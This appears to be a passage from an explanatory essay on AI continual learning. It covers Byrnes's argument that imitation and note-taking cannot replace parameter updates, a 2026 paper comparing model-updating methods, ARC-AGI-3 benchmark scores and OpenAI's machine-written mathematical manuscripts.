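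Imitation helped in the earlier studies too. Yue and colleagues found that a model can learn new reasoning patterns from a stronger model's solutions. DeepSeek's small models did better after training on its large model's solutions than after the same kind of RL.

### Byrnes on continual learning

In March 2026, Byrnes argued that a model can't learn by imitation how to keep learning. His examples of real continual learning are AlphaZero, programs that play Atari games, and people. Each has one rule for choosing the next action and another for permanently changing its synapses or parameters, and each can build on what it has already learned.

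A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, could be trained on a record of an RL program improving at the Atari game Breakout over a million steps. It might learn to play as well as the program did at the end. If the program kept running, it would continue to improve, perhaps with strategies it had never used before. Byrnes doubts that the transformer could do the same. Its parameters are fixed after training, so it would have to compute in its activations how another network turns out after millions of changes, each of which depends on the one before.

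An ideal learner with unlimited computing power could infer the program's learning rule and simulate it. Byrnes thinks the only practical way to find out what a large learning algorithm does over millions of steps is to run them all. Engineers who do that have already built a continual learner and no longer need the imitation. He makes the same objection to meta-reinforcement learning, which uses RL to train a model to become a continual learner.

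Defenders of language models point out that a model can write notes to itself. Byrnes answers with a thought experiment in which engineers remove linear algebra, and everything that depends on it, from a model's training text, then put several linear algebra textbooks in its context window. Byrnes predicts that the model couldn't answer difficult questions that go beyond the books, or develop the subject further.

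His reason is the structure of the network. To understand eigenvectors, a learner first has to understand matrices and how to multiply them. A transformer processes its text through a fixed number of layers for each new token (61 in DeepSeek-V3), and each layer can build only on earlier ones. If the chain of new ideas is too long for those layers, the model can't make sense of the book in time to write a useful token. It then has to interpret the book again for the next token, with its parameters unchanged.

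A critic replied that writing removes the limit on the number of consecutive steps. A 61-layer model that writes 1,000 tokens can run up to 61,000 layers in sequence, because each token goes back to the first layer as input. The model could write a clear explanation of matrices, then use it in its early layers to understand eigenvectors. RL could teach it to write explanations that its early layers can use, and to try another when one doesn't help.

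Each token carries little information back to the first layer, though. DeepSeek-V3 chooses each token from about 129,000, so a token carries at most 17 bits. The model can look up other results from its late layers only in layers that are at least as late. Byrnes added that textbooks already contain good explanations, and that notes are just more text like them. If a student who had spent weeks on linear algebra could send her notes back to her earlier self, she would still need weeks to understand them then.

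The student is his best example, because her notes don't replace the changes in her brain. But a model could come close to rewriting its earlier notes a thousand times and testing each version, which she can't do. The critic agreed that today's models would fail the test and disagreed only about future ones. Nobody has run the experiment, and the result would be hard to interpret. Removing everything that depends on linear algebra would remove much of modern physics, statistics and computing, and the model might fail for lack of those.

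The two sides also disagree about what counts as learning. A model that works for eight hours in an unfamiliar codebase seems to learn how the code fits together. Byrnes says that someone who had read code day and night for a hundred years could do such work by recombining what they already knew. On this view, success on long tasks in familiar fields is weak evidence that a model can learn continually.

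Byrnes accepts that a language model that kept training on its own results would count as a continual learner, because its parameters would change. But he doesn't believe that a closed system of such models could come up with useful new concepts and get them into its own parameters. Others are more optimistic. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* quotes Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, as saying that continual learning may be "not as difficult as it seems". His colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026.

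### When the parameters have to change

*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compares eight ways of updating an 8-billion-parameter language model. Some change only its instructions or notes, some change its parameters, and others compress its context. The paper tests what the model gains and loses as it works through several series of tasks.

In one series, the model was trained on software tool use, then finance, then biology. GEPA, a method that rewrites the model's instructions, raised the model's finance score by almost 40 percentage points, but nearly all of that gain disappeared after the biology stage. The most stable method, SDFT, changed the model's parameters while keeping its answers close to those of its previous version. Only SDFT ended with scores in all three subjects at least as high as at the start.

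A second series used facts that changed on Wikipedia between November 2025 and February 2026. SDFT did badly because it holds on to old answers, which were now out of date, and it also damaged knowledge of facts that had stayed the same. GEPA learned the most new facts but also harmed knowledge of old ones. GRPO, the reward method behind R1-Zero, raised scores by 1.6 points on average and by 6.2 at its best stage, with little damage to other knowledge.

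The ranking of the methods changed again when the model had to predict from a company's annual report whether its shares would rise or fall in the next 30 days. Reports contain little information about this, so foolish predictions often turn out right and sensible ones wrong. GRPO got worse on both past and future years because it reinforced any prediction that turned out right, even by luck. SDFT reached about 62 percent on future years.

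Notes did help in tasks where each step depended on the one before, such as creating a label in Gmail, renaming it and applying it to a message. A larger model completed 46.5 percent of three-step tasks with a file of advice from earlier attempts, and 32.4 percent without it. Training the smaller model's parameters to imitate a stronger model raised its completion rate from 0 to 40 percent. Both models failed nearly all ten-step tasks.

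The researchers conclude that notes and instructions alone are insufficient in most of these settings. This supports Byrnes to some extent, but the model was small and didn't use extended reasoning, so a large reasoning model might make better use of its notes. None of the tasks required learning a new system of concepts that build on one another, like linear algebra. The results also show that changing the parameters is not enough by itself, because the right kind of change depends on whether the world has changed, which a learner usually has to find out.

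A model might learn to make some of these decisions. *Self-Consolidating Language Models* (2026) describes a form of meta-reinforcement learning in which a language model chooses where to update its own parameters as it processes a stream of texts. Its reward depends on how much it learns and how much it forgets. Both comparisons with biology apply here, since an outer loop trains the model to learn and the model then changes its own parameters during its lifetime.

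### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, a test that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, comes closer to testing whether a player can learn something new within one lifetime. It consists of unfamiliar games without instructions, so the player has to discover what the actions do and what the goal is. People can solve all of the games. The foundation reports the following scores.

| Model | Date (2026) | Score |
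| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6, the best at release | March | 0.50% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.16% |
| GPT-6 Astra, standard harness | September | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra, harness with OpenAI's context management | September | 99.9% |

A harness is the software that connects a model to the game. ARC Prize treats the standard harness as the fair basis for comparing models. The two September results came out on the same day for the same model, so the difference between them suggests that much of what the model lacked on the standard harness was a good way to keep track of its experience. So for short games, a model with fixed parameters can learn enough if its context is managed well.

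This is evidence against the view that fixed models fail at every unfamiliar task. It doesn't refute Byrnes's narrower claim, because a new game can combine familiar ideas, such as keys, walls and matching shapes, without requiring a long chain of new concepts. Dubey and colleagues showed how much such ideas help people, and a language model learns them from human text. Its developers may also have trained it on similar games. The score therefore measures what a model with this preparation can learn in a game. It is unknown how much of that preparation came from reward training.

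Small programs that learned from scratch entered a preview contest for the benchmark in 2025. The winner, StochasticGoose, scored 12.58 percent. It trained a small network during play to predict which actions would change the screen, and tried those actions more often. The runner-up scored 6.71 percent by mapping the screens it had visited and learning which actions led to progress. The contest used only a few games, so these scores aren't comparable with the later ones.

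These entries are much closer than GPT-6 Astra to the claim about one lifetime, because their networks started with no information about the games and learned as they played. But the useful signal still came mostly from watching the screen. A beginner finishes levels too rarely to learn from that alone, so the winning program's engineer built in a strategy of looking for actions that change something. The program therefore didn't have to discover this strategy, which helps in almost any game.

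### New mathematics

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model. They include a result about where the Riemann zeta function has no zeros and a proof of the Hodge conjecture for abelian varieties with complex multiplication, a special class of geometric objects. Many come with proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. OpenAI warned that results without such proofs could contain errors. Even when a proof has been checked, someone has to confirm that its formal statement matches the claim in the manuscript, and mathematicians will need time to judge which results matter.

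If even a small part of this work holds up, a learner trained partly on human data can solve problems that no human had solved. This would refute the idea that such systems can only repeat known solutions. The problems also go well beyond the school competitions on which Yue and colleagues compared models. Proofs are the kind of problem best suited to reward training, because a checker can grade an attempt within minutes without needing the answer in advance.

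Byrnes had already noted this advantage in an earlier system that used Lean to check its proofs. People did mathematics for thousands of years without proof checkers, so they must have had some other way to tell whether they were on the right track. He also wrote in the spring that language models had not yet invented useful new concepts, as opposed to proofs. The manuscripts will provide better evidence on this once mathematicians have read them, since Lean can't check whether a concept is useful.

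To measure what reward contributed, a researcher could take the same model before its RL, give it the same checker and allow it a very large number of attempts. If it eventually found the same proofs, RL would have made the search faster; otherwise, RL would have enabled the model to find proofs it couldn't find before. Nobody outside OpenAI can make this comparison while the model remains unreleased. Both versions would still start with the mathematics in their pretraining text, which took people more than two thousand years to work out.
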